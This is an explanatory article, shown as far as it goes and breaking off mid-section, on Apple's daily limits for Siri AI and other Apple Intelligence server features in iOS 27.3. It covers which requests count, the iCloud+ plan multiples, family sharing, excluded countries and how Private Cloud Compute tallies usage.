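# Apple's daily limits on Siri AI and the higher allowances for iCloud+ subscribers

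## What is Siri AI, and when did Apple announce limits on it?

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches. Apple released it on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, the iPhone's operating system, and the matching systems for its other devices. Siri AI runs partly on the user's device and partly on Apple's servers. In November 2026 Apple began testing daily limits on the work done on its servers, with higher allowances for people who pay for iCloud+, its storage subscription. The limits also cover other parts of Apple Intelligence (Apple's name for all the AI features in its devices), such as image generation and photo editing.

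### What the new Siri does

The older Siri mostly handled short commands, such as setting a timer, calling someone or playing a song. It handled requests poorly if they took several steps or depended on what the user had just asked. Apple (2026) announced its replacement, Siri AI, on 8 June at its yearly developer conference, WWDC, and gave examples of what it can do. Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos to find a restaurant a friend recommended in a text or the confirmation number in an old hotel email. It can also use what is on the screen. If a text arrives about a potluck dinner, the user can discuss what to bring and then have Siri add a recipe to the Notes app. For general questions, such as where to see the next solar eclipse, it searches the web for current information and writes an answer, and the user can ask follow-up questions.

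It also acts inside apps, for instance by drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them through iCloud, so a conversation started on a Mac can continue on an iPhone.

Opinions of Siri AI vary. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) called the assistant "oft delayed" but reported that it could answer complex questions in early testing. Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) cited early reviews of HomeView, Apple's new home display, in which Siri AI still failed at some basic tasks.

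Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and all models from the iPhone 16 onwards. It also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, the MacBook Neo and the Vision Pro headset. It works on the Apple Watch from the Series 9, Ultra 2 and SE 3 onwards, but only with a compatible iPhone nearby.

iPhones and iPads in the European Union did not get Siri AI with iOS 27. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. Macs and Vision Pro headsets in the EU were still to get Siri AI. Apple included the Apple Watch in the EU release in one press release of 8 June but excluded it in another. China was to get neither Siri AI nor the other new features while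 Apple worked through the regulatory requirements there.

### Models on the device and models on a server

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, and answering a request means doing arithmetic with them. A phone has the memory and battery for only a fairly small model. When that model is enough, the request can stay on the phone and costs Apple nothing, because it runs on hardware the customer has already paid for. A bigger model can do harder things but needs a data centre, where each request takes up time on machines that Apple has to pay for. Users also tend to send their requests at the same hours. Daily limits make sense only for requests sent to the data centre.

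Apple's own models, the Apple Foundation Models, come in both kinds. Apple (2026) said in its June announcement of the new Apple Intelligence features that it had built these models in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models. Engadget reports that Apple used Gemini in training them. Two of the server models, AFM Cloud and AFM Cloud Pro, appear by name in Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating tasks.

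Some features use models on the device, and others use models on Apple's servers. Call Context, which brings up a booking reference when the user calls an airline, runs entirely on the device. The new Image Playground, which makes photorealistic pictures from a description, uses a model on Apple's servers. Siri AI uses both. The index of the user's messages and files stays on the device, while the models that interpret a request can run in either place. At the June announcement, Apple's strongest on-device model ran only on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, the M5 Vision Pro, and newer iPads and Macs with at least 12 GB of memory. An iPhone 15 Pro gets Siri AI, but not the more expressive voices and better dictation that this model provides.

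Apple promises that its server system, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), does not store the personal data in a request or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and says that outside experts can check this at any time. This promise is unusual for a cloud service, and awkward for Apple because it now also has to count each customer's requests.

iCloud+ is older and much duller. Every Apple customer gets a small amount of free online storage for photos, backups and files, and iCloud+ sells more of it, in monthly plans from 50 GB for $0.99 up to 12 TB. In MacRumors' *iCloud+ Is Starting to Look Like Apple's Paid AI Tier* (2026), the subscription figures as something people bought to stop their iPhone nagging them about space, until Apple gave it "a second job" with iOS 27.

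Apple uses the word "beta" in two ways here. Usually it means an unfinished version of an operating system, released for testing first to developers and then to any member of the public who signs up. The last test version, called the release candidate, goes out to everyone unless a late fault turns up. iOS 27 went through these stages between June and September. Apple also labels Siri AI a "beta" within the finished iOS 27, to warn that the assistant is still rough. So an iPhone owner who has never installed test software is using a "beta" Siri, while the daily limits are in a beta of the whole operating system, which most owners do not have.

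### From a note in June to a price list in November

Apple first mentioned limits on the day it announced Siri AI. In the availability notes at the end of a long press release, *WWDC26* (2026), it said that some Apple Intelligence features, "including image generation", would have daily limits "because they rely on powerful server models", and that "most" iCloud+ plans would bring increased access. Apple repeated this in its release on Apple Intelligence but not in the one on Siri AI, and its only example was image generation, so a reader in June could reasonably have concluded that the limits were about making pictures. In *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27*, MacRumors noticed the word "most" and correctly guessed that the cheapest plan might not qualify.

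Apple linked the limits to Siri on 9 September, the day of its autumn iPhone event. A new support page listed Siri AI first among the features that depend on server models, followed by photo editing, Image Playground, the cloud models in Shortcuts, and other developers' apps that use PCC. The page said that limits on these features would arrive "in the future", that a feature that hit its limit would come back "after a time out period", and that increased access would be available "for a fee". 9to5Mac's *Apple shares more details about Apple Intelligence usage limits and terms* noted that Apple didn't say how large the limits would be or when they would start. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* added that Apple hadn't given the amount of the fee either, and cited the June remark about iCloud+ to suggest that Apple would most likely charge for the extra access through that service.

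Apple published usage terms the same day, separate from the daily limits. They let the company slow down or suspend "excessive, abusive, automated" use on any plan. Apple judges this partly by volume and frequency.

iOS 27 came out five days later, as AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) reported, and included the Siri that Apple had long promised. In May, according to MacRumors, Apple had agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US class action over the late launch, or roughly $25 for each eligible iPhone. Siri AI started in English only. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026) listed French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish as due in October. Apple announced more languages on October 26, the same day it released iOS 27.2, which let Siri recall earlier conversations.

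Apple began testing the next update, iOS 27.3, on 3 November. MacRumors' *Everything New in the iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) described it as the biggest update since the September launch. The limits came with the second beta on 16 November, when Apple also rewrote its support page. *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) reproduced the new text and its table of plans, which lists allowances from up to twice the free amount on the 200 GB plan to up to 20 times on the 12 TB plan.

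Since September, Apple had replaced the unspecified fee with existing iCloud+ plans and the vague time-out with a daily limit. It now said that simple Siri commands would keep working after a user reached the limit, and it had changed the timing from "in the future" to "starting with the 27.3 release". Apple still did not give the size of the free allowance, although its table listed the paid allowances as multiples of it. Hackett compared the table to a "Bezos chart", a jibe at graphs without numbers. Later that month Chawake (2026), in *Siri AI usage limits reportedly start at 20 tokens a day*, relayed a figure from the beta, which Apple has not confirmed.

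It is not quite certain what begins with 27.3. Apple mentions the limits and the greater access that comes with eligible iCloud+ plans in one sentence, which ends with "starting with the 27.3 release". The date could apply to the limits or only to the paid increase, in which case some limit may already apply in the current public version. The press mostly took the first reading. Gizchina wrote that the limits start with the final release, and AppleInsider's *Apple announces Siri AI daily usage limits and charges* (2026) reported that both the limits and the fees would launch with iOS 27.3. This reading is probably correct, as it fits the September page, which described limits of any kind as still to come.

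As of 7 December 2026, Apple had not released iOS 27.3 to the public. A third beta went to developers on 30 November and to public testers a day later, according to Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026), which forecast the finished version for mid-December. The release candidate followed on 7 December, as Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates [Download]*, reported. The public release of iOS 27.2 came exactly one week after its release candidate, and the same gap would put the release of iOS 27.3 around 14 December.

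### What "2027 software releases" means

The support page has caused confusion about the timing because Apple writes that Siri AI and Apple Intelligence are free "starting with the 2027 software releases", which readers can naturally take as a date. Viticci read it that way in *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027*, telling MacStories readers that daily limits would cap Siri AI "in 2027".

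The phrase almost certainly refers to the version 27 systems, such as iOS 27 and macOS 27. iDownloadBlog's *Apple releases iOS 26, iPadOS 26, macOS 26, watchOS 26, tvOS 26* explained a year earlier that Apple gave the number 26 to software released between September 2025 and September 2026. By the same rule, 27 covers the twelve months from September 2026, most of which fall in 2027.

Apple's own usage also suggests that "2027" refers to the software versions released that autumn, including iOS 27. In the June press release, Apple wrote that "the 2027 releases" made its products faster and more reliable, under a heading about the systems it was presenting that day and would ship in the autumn. It used the phrase again on the September support page, five days before iOS 27 came out, when explaining when users could try the new Apple Intelligence. If "2027" had meant the calendar year, Apple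 would have been telling customers to wait until January for something it was about to release on Monday. The November page also describes what Siri AI can do "in the 2027 software releases", and people had already been using it for two months by then.

Apple has not defined the phrase in these documents, so this is an inference, though no other meaning seems to fit. If the 27.3 update arrives in mid-December 2026 as expected, the paid allowances will start a couple of weeks before 2027, the year in Viticci's headline.

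## Which requests count, and what happens at the limit?

The daily limits cover only work that Apple's servers do. Apple sorts this work into four categories on its November support page, which Viticci and Hackett both quote at length:

- Siri AI
- Images: Image Playground and the photo-editing tools, including Clean Up (which removes unwanted people and objects), Extend (which adds to a picture beyond its edges) and Spatial Reframing (which changes how a photo is framed)
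- Workflows and automation: the AFM Cloud and AFM Cloud Pro models in Shortcuts
- Other companies' apps, when they use Apple's models in Private Cloud Compute

The list is incomplete. Apple writes that the limited features "include, but aren't limited to" these categories, and that it also sets daily limits on "other features", which it does not name. The list omits writing tools, another part of Apple Intelligence, so it is unclear whether a long rewrite would count if a server did the work. In the September version of the page, Apple also mentioned video summaries in the Home app, but the limit there, which depends on the iCloud+ plan, is on the number of cameras rather than requests per day.

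People cannot easily tell from the screen which features use a server. Schock (2026), in *Apple Intelligence: Tageslimit für KI-Funktionen kommt*, gives the example of erasing a passer-by from a holiday photo, which looks like a minor edit but counts toward the daily limit because Apple's servers do it. Call Context's booking look-ups seem at least as clever, but they should never count because they need no server.

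*Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited* (Khan, 2026) reports that each device gets its own allowance in each category. A person who uses up the image allowance on an iPhone should still be able to ask Siri hard questions on that phone, or edit more photos on an iPad. Hackett instead describes the limits as applying to each feature, which would give Clean Up and Image Playground separate allowances.

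Khan's version fits Apple's wording better. In September, Apple listed the photo tools and Image Playground separately and wrote that limits might vary "by feature". In November, it grouped them under "Images" and changed the phrase to "by feature category". If Apple meant something by the change, removing people from photos will leave less of the day's allowance for making pictures in Image Playground.

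### Everyday and advanced requests

Apple counts advanced requests towards the Siri AI limit, but not everyday requests. It describes advanced requests only as "more complex" and otherwise gives examples.

Apple's examples of everyday requests are setting a three-minute timer and "Text Mark that Annika's party is at 123 Main Street." Gizchina adds setting alarms, and Hackett adds creating calendar events. One of Apple's two examples of advanced requests is also a text to Mark, but the user asks Siri to include the party's address and when they need to leave home to arrive on time. In the other, the user asks Siri to add a summary of a note about a San Francisco trip to an email draft.

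Both requests end with Siri texting Mark. In the everyday version, the user supplies the recipient and the message, so Siri only has to recognise the command, find Mark in the contacts and send the text.

In the advanced version, Siri has to find the party's address and starting time, perhaps in an old message or a calendar entry. It then needs to know where home is, look up the journey time and calculate when they need to leave before it can write the message. In the email example, Siri must find the right note, shorten it sensibly and work out which draft the user means by "this email draft".

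Judging by these examples, a request counts as everyday if the user has already done the thinking. Apple has not stated this rule, so the classifications of the following requests are inferences.

"Remind me at six to leave for the party" is almost certainly an everyday request, because the user supplies the time and the wording. "Remind me when I need to leave for the party" is probably advanced, because Siri would have to do the same search and calculation as for the longer text to Mark.

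It is harder to tell whether "Text Mark the address for Annika's party" would count toward the limit. This is the first half of Apple's example of an advanced request, without the part about when to leave. Siri still has to search the user's messages, but it has only one thing to find and nothing to calculate. Apple's example combines the search with the calculation, so it doesn't show whether the search alone would count. The answer may also depend on the phone, because an iPhone with Apple's strongest on-device model might manage the search by itself.

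Asking where to see the next solar eclipse is probably an advanced request, even though the question is short, because Siri has to search the web and write an answer. A weather forecast also comes from the internet, but Gizchina assumes that someone who only asks about the weather may never reach the limit. That seems right, because the older Siri could fetch a forecast without a large AI model. So going online probably doesn't make a request advanced by itself.

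Apple's examples are all single requests, so they are little help in working out how it counts a conversation. If someone asks about the eclipse, then about nearby hotels, then about trains, Apple could reasonably count that as one request or three.

### Reaching the limit

Apple promises to notify users when they reach the Siri AI limit but doesn't promise an earlier warning, so the notice could arrive in the middle of a task, such as planning a trip.

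From then on, Siri does not carry out advanced requests until the allowance resets or the user moves to an eligible iCloud+ plan. Apple's word for this is "paused", but the user probably has to ask again, rather than wait for Siri to finish the request after the reset, because some answers, such as when to leave for a party, would be of little use the next day.

Everyday requests keep working after a user passes the limit. In *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap*, Velasco (2026) expects Siri to then behave much as it did in the past, and calls this "a significant downgrade" for people who have got used to talking to it more freely. Velasco made this prediction the day after the limits appeared in the beta, and did not report having reached the limit.

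If Apple applies its own examples consistently, users can partly get around the pause. A user who looks up the address and works out the journey time can still dictate the finished text to Mark, because that is an everyday request. Those manual steps take a few minutes, which is roughly the time Siri AI was supposed to save.

Apple writes in its usage terms that a feature at its limit "may become unavailable" or may offer only part of what it normally does. Siri does the latter. The image tools have no obvious equivalent of an everyday Siri request, so Image Playground, which needs a server, will probably stop altogether until the reset. Apple also confirms that people can keep using other features on the device in the meantime.

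A user who reaches the limit can wait, pay for a higher allowance, or switch to another compatible device if they have one, since each device has its own free allowance. The wait is usually less than a day. Upgrading raises the monthly bill, and the cheapest iCloud+ plan does not raise the limit. Upgrading makes more sense for someone who runs out before lunch every day than for someone who runs out at ten in the evening and would save only two hours.

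### When the allowance resets

Khan and Schock both report that the allowance resets around midnight in the user's time zone and that any unused part does not carry over. This suits people who ask a few things every day better than people who plan a whole holiday in one evening.

The allowance resets at midnight in the time zone of the user's Apple Account region, even when they are travelling. In winter, a British user's allowance would therefore reset at 9 a.m. in Tokyo or 7 p.m. in New York. Gizchina gives the reset as midnight "local time", which is right for people at home but would mislead anyone travelling in another time zone.

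Apple probably uses the account's region instead of the phone's clock so that people can't get a second allowance by switching the phone to a time zone where midnight has already passed. The rule is less clear in countries with several time zones, such as the United States, because an Apple Account's region is normally a whole country. Khan does not explain which time zone applies to a New Yorker visiting Los Angeles.

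People who have not signed in to an Apple Account have no account region, and their allowance resets after about 24 hours. Khan does not specify when the 24 hours begin. If they begin when the user reaches the limit, someone who runs out at 11 p.m. would wait until about 11 p.m. the next day, while a signed-in user would wait an hour. If they begin with the first counted request, the wait would usually be shorter.

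Neither Viticci nor Hackett quotes the reset rules, so the details for travellers and signed-out users rest on Khan's summary of them.

### Limits that can change

Apple says limits may vary by feature category, "request complexity", "system demand", and "system policies, and other factors". It has not committed to a fixed number of requests a day that people could learn and plan around. Most of this wording was already on the September page, where MacRumors noted the variation by feature, complexity and demand.

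Complexity could matter in two ways. Summarising a year of emails takes far more computing than summarising one note, so Apple might deduct more of the allowance for the bigger job. Or it might set a lower limit for demanding kinds of request. The wording allows either, and the effect on the user would be similar, because a few large jobs could use up an allowance that would otherwise last all day.

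"System demand" refers to how busy the servers are. Hackett took it to mean that the limits may change with current conditions. The allowance could be smaller on Christmas morning, for example, when many people are trying out new iPhones. This would fit Apple's stated reason for the limits, which is to keep the service reliable for everyone. But Apple has not explained whether an allowance can shrink after someone has started using it that day, or only from one day to the next. "System policies" and "other factors" could cover almost anything else.

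A server may also refuse a request for reasons unrelated to a published allowance. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, a post on Apple's developer site, a programmer testing an app on a beta of macOS 27 reported that Private Cloud Compute handled one request and refused the next, although every quota reading still looked normal. The test involved an app rather than Siri and took place before Apple published the daily limits.

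Apple's usage terms also let it change which features have limits, and how large those limits are, at any time. It can suspend or remove any part of Apple Intelligence without notice, and it accepts no liability for doing so. If Apple changes the terms, people accept the new version by continuing to use the features. Apple calls the Siri AI limit "generous" on its support page, but the terms would allow it to halve the limit next month.

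Service can still be interrupted for people who stay within the daily allowance, because the terms separately prohibit excessive use. That rule also covers use that affects other people or the availability of the service, and Apple may consider patterns of use, the complexity of the requests and how busy the system is. Apple can investigate people who break the terms and end their access.

The same rule covers "automated" use, which is odd because one of Apple's four categories is called "Workflows and automation". Apple presumably wants to stop scripts that flood its servers, not a shortcut that summarises someone's calendar each morning. But the terms do not distinguish between the two, and they leave the judgement to Apple. Companies often write such terms broadly so that they can deal with abuse they have not anticipated, and most customers will probably never notice this one.

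The ordinary limit is a more practical worry because people have to decide whether the free allowance is enough for them. Gizchina advises those without a suitable iCloud+ plan to see how fast it runs out in the beta before paying for more. This is sensible, but if the limits change with demand, one day's use may be a poor guide to the next. The beta also has far fewer users than the finished system will have, so the servers may be under less strain. Even someone who reaches the limit may struggle to tell why. After 40 Siri requests in a day, for example, the cause could be the number of questions or two long summaries that morning.

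## How much more do iCloud+ subscribers get, and how are families and countries treated?

iCloud+ raises the daily limits only from the 200 GB plan upwards. A customer who pays $0.99 a month for 50 GB gets the same allowance as someone who pays nothing. The table takes its US prices from Apple's *iCloud+* page and its multiples from Apple's November table, which Hackett copied. The camera numbers come from the September version of Apple's support page. "Standard" means the standard device limit, Apple's name for the free daily allowance.

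| Plan | US price per month | Daily limit | Price per extra standard allowance | Home cameras with AI features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Standard | – | None |
| 50 GB | $0.99 | Standard | – | None |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times standard | $2.99 | None |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times standard | $2.50 | Up to 1 |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times standard | $3.33 | Up to 2 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times standard | $3.16 | Up to 5 |

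The 200 GB plan is also the cheapest one that gives access to the AFM Cloud Pro model in Shortcuts.

People who already pay for 200 GB or more should get the increase at no extra charge, because Apple is keeping the plans at their current prices, according to Gizchina. Apple has not announced a plan for Siri AI alone, so anyone who wants a higher limit on advanced requests has to buy storage too, even if they don't need it.

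### What "up to" means

Every multiple in Apple's table starts with "up to", but the press often drops those words. Velasco writes that the 200 GB plan gives users "2x the usage", and Gizchina writes that it "doubles the daily limit". Apple promises less than that, because "up to 2 times" sets a maximum and the table gives no minimum. A plan that gave one and a half times the free allowance on a busy afternoon would still match Apple's description.

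Apple may have chosen the wording because the limits can vary. Family plans may be another reason. If several people share the same increase, one of them gets the full multiple only on days when the others don't use it.

The multiple applies to one device's allowance. Someone with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac has three free allowances, one on each, and it's unclear whether "up to 2 times" means that all three double.

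Nor can a customer convert the multiples into a number of requests while Apple keeps the standard limit to itself.

### What the extra allowance costs

Every device gets one standard allowance free, so subscribers pay only for extra allowances. They get up to one extra on the 200 GB plan, four on the 2 TB plan, nine on the 6 TB plan and nineteen on the 12 TB plan. The fourth column of the table shows each plan's monthly price divided by its maximum number of extra allowances.

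The 2 TB plan is the cheapest by this measure, at about $2.50 for each extra allowance. The two largest plans cost more per allowance than the smallest eligible one because Apple prices them by storage. All three of the larger plans cost almost exactly $5 per terabyte, so a customer who moves from 2 TB to 6 TB pays three times as much for three times the space, but the AI multiple only doubles, from 5 to 10.

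For someone who already has a plan, the cost of the next step matters more than the average:

- From 50 GB to 200 GB costs $2 more a month and adds up to one allowance.
- From 200 GB to 2 TB costs $7 more and adds up to three, or about $2.33 each.
- From 2 TB to 6 TB costs $20 more and adds up to five, or $4 each.
- From 6 TB to 12 TB costs $30 more and adds up to ten, or $3 each.

The step from 2 TB to 6 TB is therefore the worst value for anyone who cares only about Siri.

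These sums ignore the value of the storage, which makes them misleading for most subscribers. A person with 150 GB of photos needs the 200 GB plan anyway and gets the extra requests at no added cost. A person with 20 GB of files who moves from the 50 GB plan to the 200 GB plan for Siri pays $2 more a month and may never use the additional 150 GB. Few people could justify the 12 TB plan for Siri alone, since most of the $59.99 would go toward unused storage.

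The calculations also assume that Apple provides the full multiple every day and that the customer uses all of it. If the 2 TB plan gave three times the standard limit on an average day, each extra allowance would cost about $5 instead of $2.50. A subscriber who reaches the free limit only on Sundays would also pay more for each extra allowance used, because the plan's price stays the same.

iCloud+ prices and plan contents differ outside the US. Apple raised prices in several countries in July (Mendes, 2026, *Apple raises iCloud+ subscription prices in several countries*). In some countries, every paid plan, even the 50 GB one, now includes the video service Apple TV and the games service Apple Arcade, according to MacRumors' *iCloud+ Now Includes Apple TV, Apple Arcade, and Curated Apple Music Stations* (2026). Customers there would also have to put a value on the films and games to work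 out what the AI allowance costs.

### Home cameras and Apple One

The larger plans also add AI features for home security cameras that work with HomeKit Secure Video, Apple's system for storing camera recordings in iCloud. MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage Get Two New Perks* (2026) lists written descriptions of recordings, clip search, and automatic selection of noteworthy clips.

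A household with one camera needs the 2 TB plan for these features. Two cameras require the 6 TB plan, which costs $20 more a month. Three to five cameras require the 12 TB plan at $59.99 a month, or about $20 per camera for three and about $12 per camera for five.

AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence HomeKit Secure Video summaries cost up to $60 per month* (2026) called the summaries "very useful" but warned that customers would "have to really want" them at these prices. That seems fair for anyone who doesn't need terabytes of storage. Apple wrote in September that the camera numbers may change, and its November table of plans omits them.

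Some people get their iCloud storage through Apple One, a bundle of Apple's subscriptions. MacRumors wrote in July that subscribers to the Family bundle ($25.95 a month) and the Premier bundle ($37.95 a month) "should" get both the higher AI limits and the camera features. This was an expectation, and Apple's table, released four months later, has no row for Apple One.

Apple One Individual has traditionally come with 50 GB of iCloud storage, Family with 200 GB, and Premier with 2 TB. If Apple treats each bundle like the iCloud+ plan with the same storage, Individual subscribers would get no increase, Family subscribers would get up to 2 times the standard limit, and Premier subscribers would get up to 5 times.

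Apple's September support page says the camera features start with the 2 TB plan, so a Family bundle subscriber with 200 GB would probably get more Siri requests but no camera summaries. MacRumors assumed in July that both perks would start at 200 GB, which was probably wrong for the cameras.

### Sharing a plan with a family

An iCloud+ subscriber can share the plan with up to five other people at no extra cost through Family Sharing, Apple's system for linking the accounts of a household. Apple's *Share iCloud+ with your family* explains that members share the plan's space and features but keep their own accounts, so their photos and documents stay private. The other members must accept before they get access, according to Apple's *Buy more iCloud storage with iCloud+*.

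Members of a family plan share one increase. Velasco describes usage on these plans as "pooled", and Gizchina reports that each device uses its own free allowance first and then draws on the iCloud+ pool, which the whole family shares. Both are press accounts of Apple's rules, and the passages that Hackett and Viticci quote from the support page do not cover families.

Family members share the extra requests much as they share iCloud storage, so one person could presumably use up the day's extra requests for everyone. Gizchina doesn't mention any share being reserved for each person. The free allowance stays with each device, so relatives can't use it up.

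The pool may also be separate for each category, since the free limits are separate and Apple's table expresses the increase as a multiple of them. In that case, a daughter who makes many pictures in Image Playground would use up the family's extra images but not its extra Siri requests. If one pool covers all the categories, her pictures would also reduce the number of extra Siri requests left for the family. The published descriptions fit either arrangement.

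#### A family of four on the 2 TB plan

Suppose two parents and two children each have one iPhone and share the 2 TB plan. Suppose also that "up to 5 times" means one free allowance plus up to four extra ones, which make up the pool.

Without the plan, the family has four standard allowances a day, one on each phone. The plan adds a shared pool of up to four more, for a total of up to eight. If all four people use Siri heavily and split the pool evenly, each gets two allowances, which is what one person could get from the $2.99 plan. If only the mother exceeds her standard allowance, she can use the whole pool and get five, while the others keep one each. If she and her son both need more and split the pool evenly, they get three each.

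If the press accounts of a pool are right, the four people would share up to five allowances, rather than getting five each, or twenty in all. At best, one person at a time could use the full multiple.

The shared plan is still good value for this family. It costs $9.99 a month and comes with 2 TB of storage, while four separate 200 GB plans would cost $11.96 and come with 800 GB in total. The separate plans would give the family the same total of eight allowances, but nobody could use what another person had left over. With six people on a shared plan, the most it allows, the total would be ten allowances, or about 1.7 each.

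The size of the pool is uncertain. Apple may add all five allowances to the free ones, which would give the family nine in total. The difference is small on this plan, but it would matter more on the 200 GB plan because the pool would hold two extra allowances instead of one.

#### Several devices

Extra devices add free allowances. If one of the children also has an iPad that runs Siri AI, the family's total rises from eight to nine. The iPad's free allowance can only be used on the iPad, but family members can use the pool across their devices.

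A person living alone with several devices gets a smaller relative increase than the table suggests. Someone with an iPhone and an iPad has two free allowances, and the 200 GB plan adds at most one more, a 50% increase. For someone who also has a Mac, the plan raises the total from three to at most four. The plan doubles the limit only for someone who asks all their questions on one device, though many people do ask nearly all of theirs on their phone.

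#### When the family's allowance resets

Khan reports that a Family Sharing group's limits reset according to the time zone of the person who bought the plan. He gives no reason, but a shared pool almost requires a single reset time. If the pool refilled at each member's midnight, a family spread over three time zones could get three refills a day. The purchaser's time zone is the obvious choice because the plan belongs to that person's account. The rule also supports the reports that families share one pool, since members with separate increases could each have kept their own reset time.

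Most families live in one time zone, so a reset tied to the purchaser's midnight won't affect them. If the purchaser lives in California and a son is at college in Boston, his share of the pool would reset at 3 a.m. his time, which matters only if he wants to use it between midnight and then. Khan's summary doesn't distinguish the pool from the free allowance, so the son's free requests might reset at his own midnight or at the same time as the pool.

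### Where Apple does not sell the increase

Customers in the UK, Brazil, South Korea and the European Union cannot raise their Siri AI limit by paying for iCloud+. That makes 30 countries, counting the EU's 27 members. *Brasil e Reino Unido ficam sem limite extra da Siri AI* (2026), published on 18 November by the Brazilian technology site TecStudio, attributes the list to Apple's support page. Apple gives no reason for the exclusion and has not said whether it is temporary. AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026), published the same day, also reported that Apple was blocking the increase in some places without explaining why.

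Siri AI still works in the UK, but only with the free allowance. British customers on the 12 TB plan get no more advanced Siri requests than users who pay Apple nothing. Once they reach the limit, they can only wait for the reset or switch to a second device.

TecStudio describes the exclusion as applying to increased access to Siri AI and doesn't mention the other categories. If that wording is literal, a British subscriber with 200 GB might still get up to twice as many pictures from Image Playground. But Apple could be using "Siri AI" to mean everything in the table, so it would be risky to buy a bigger plan expecting the extra pictures.

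The 50 GB plan brings no increase in any country, so Gizchina's statement that in Canada "the cheapest paid tier gets no extra access either" does not describe a special rule for Canada. Canada is not on TecStudio's list of exclusions, so Canadians with 200 GB or more should get the higher limits.

#### The European Union

The exclusion affects fewer people in the EU than its population suggests, because iPhones and iPads there do not have Siri AI. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act. T3 was "slightly sceptical" of Apple's warnings about what rival AI agents might do with people's data, and noted that other companies seemed able to comply with the law.

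The exclusion matters more on Macs, which were still due to get Siri AI there, because a French Mac owner could use up the free allowance and have no way to buy more. The free service also seems to have had problems at first. In *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user reported that Siri AI did not appear on a Vision Pro with a non-US account, even with the language set to English, and that many French owners had the same problem. The user considered this a fault, since Siri AI was meant to be available on that system.

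#### Why these countries?

The UK is the most surprising country on the list. In June, GB News' *Apple scraps next-generation Siri release in EU* presented the new Siri as a benefit of Brexit, because iPhone owners in Britain would get it and those in the EU would not. Five months later, Apple applied the same exclusion to both the UK and the EU.

Neither language nor a lack of iCloud+ plans explains it. Siri AI started in English, so the UK had it from the beginning, and Apple had scheduled Portuguese and Korean for October. People in all these places can also buy iCloud+ storage.

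TecStudio reports that 9to5Mac suggested the exclusion might be connected to Apple's disputes with regulators in these countries. As TecStudio notes, this is 9to5Mac's hypothesis, not Apple's explanation. It is plausible, since the EU has the Digital Markets Act, and South Korea and Brazil have both pressed Apple over its App Store rules. GB News also mentions that the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, obtained commitments from Apple to open its systems further to developers.

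The daily limits could raise a competition question, because Apple sells a larger Siri allowance only together with its own online storage, and regulators sometimes object when a company uses one popular product to sell another. In the UK, the consumer group Which? began a legal claim in 2024 that accuses Apple of steering iPhone owners towards iCloud and away from rival storage services. Apple may have left the UK out to avoid giving customers another reason to buy iCloud+ while the case is open, but no one has produced evidence of this.

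The theory also doesn't explain why Japan and the US are not on the list of excluded countries. Japan has passed a law that forces Apple to open up the iPhone, and the US government has sued Apple under competition law. Apple would be unlikely to exclude its home market, but it could have excluded Japan. If regulators are the reason, the excluded countries must have something more specific in common than a dispute with Apple.

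AppleInsider's *Sunday Reboot* (2026), an opinion column of 22 November, attributed the British exclusion to Apple's "pettiness" but also called the reason "entirely unclear". Those two claims are hard to reconcile. The exclusion also costs Apple whatever British customers would have paid for larger plans. Legal caution seems a more likely motive than spite, though that is also a guess.

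## How does Apple count requests without learning what was asked?

To set a daily limit based on a person's iCloud+ plan, Apple has to know who is asking. But PCC, its private server system, is meant to stop Apple from tying a request to a person. Most AI services don't have this conflict because they store each user's questions under an account, where they are easy to count.

A MacBook owner wondered on Apple's discussion forum in January 2026 whether the privacy design of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) prevented Apple from tracking individual use (*Does Apple Intelligence & Private Cloud Compute have usage amount limits?*, 2026). The owner used PCC heavily every day to summarise long texts and had never hit a limit.

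Apple already limited use before it introduced the new daily limits, but at a level few people would reach. When Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) sent automated test questions to the system for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, they hit a ceiling of about 1,000 requests a day. They also triggered a separate block, lasting one to two months, with as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day. Those limits existed to stop abuse, while the new ones are low enough to affect ordinary customers and depend on what each customer pays.

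Apple separates checking a user's allowance from answering the user's questions. One service checks whether the user has any allowance left and issues single-use access tokens, without seeing what the user asks. Other servers accept a token and answer the question without finding out whose token it is. A fairground can work in the same way, with visitors showing a membership card at the ticket booth and then handing over a ticket with no name on it at each ride.

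### One request, step by step

Apple has published a good deal about PCC, and two groups of researchers have tested parts of it, but Apple has not confirmed the details of the new limits. Those come from pdfu, a technology blogger who examined the second beta of iOS 27.3 and posted the findings on X on 26 November. *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3* (Levytam, 2026) and *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (Gizchina, 2026) relayed the findings in English, and *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (IT之家, 2026) gave a longer account in Chinese.

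Suppose someone asks Siri to find the restaurant a friend recommended, and the phone needs a server model to do it.

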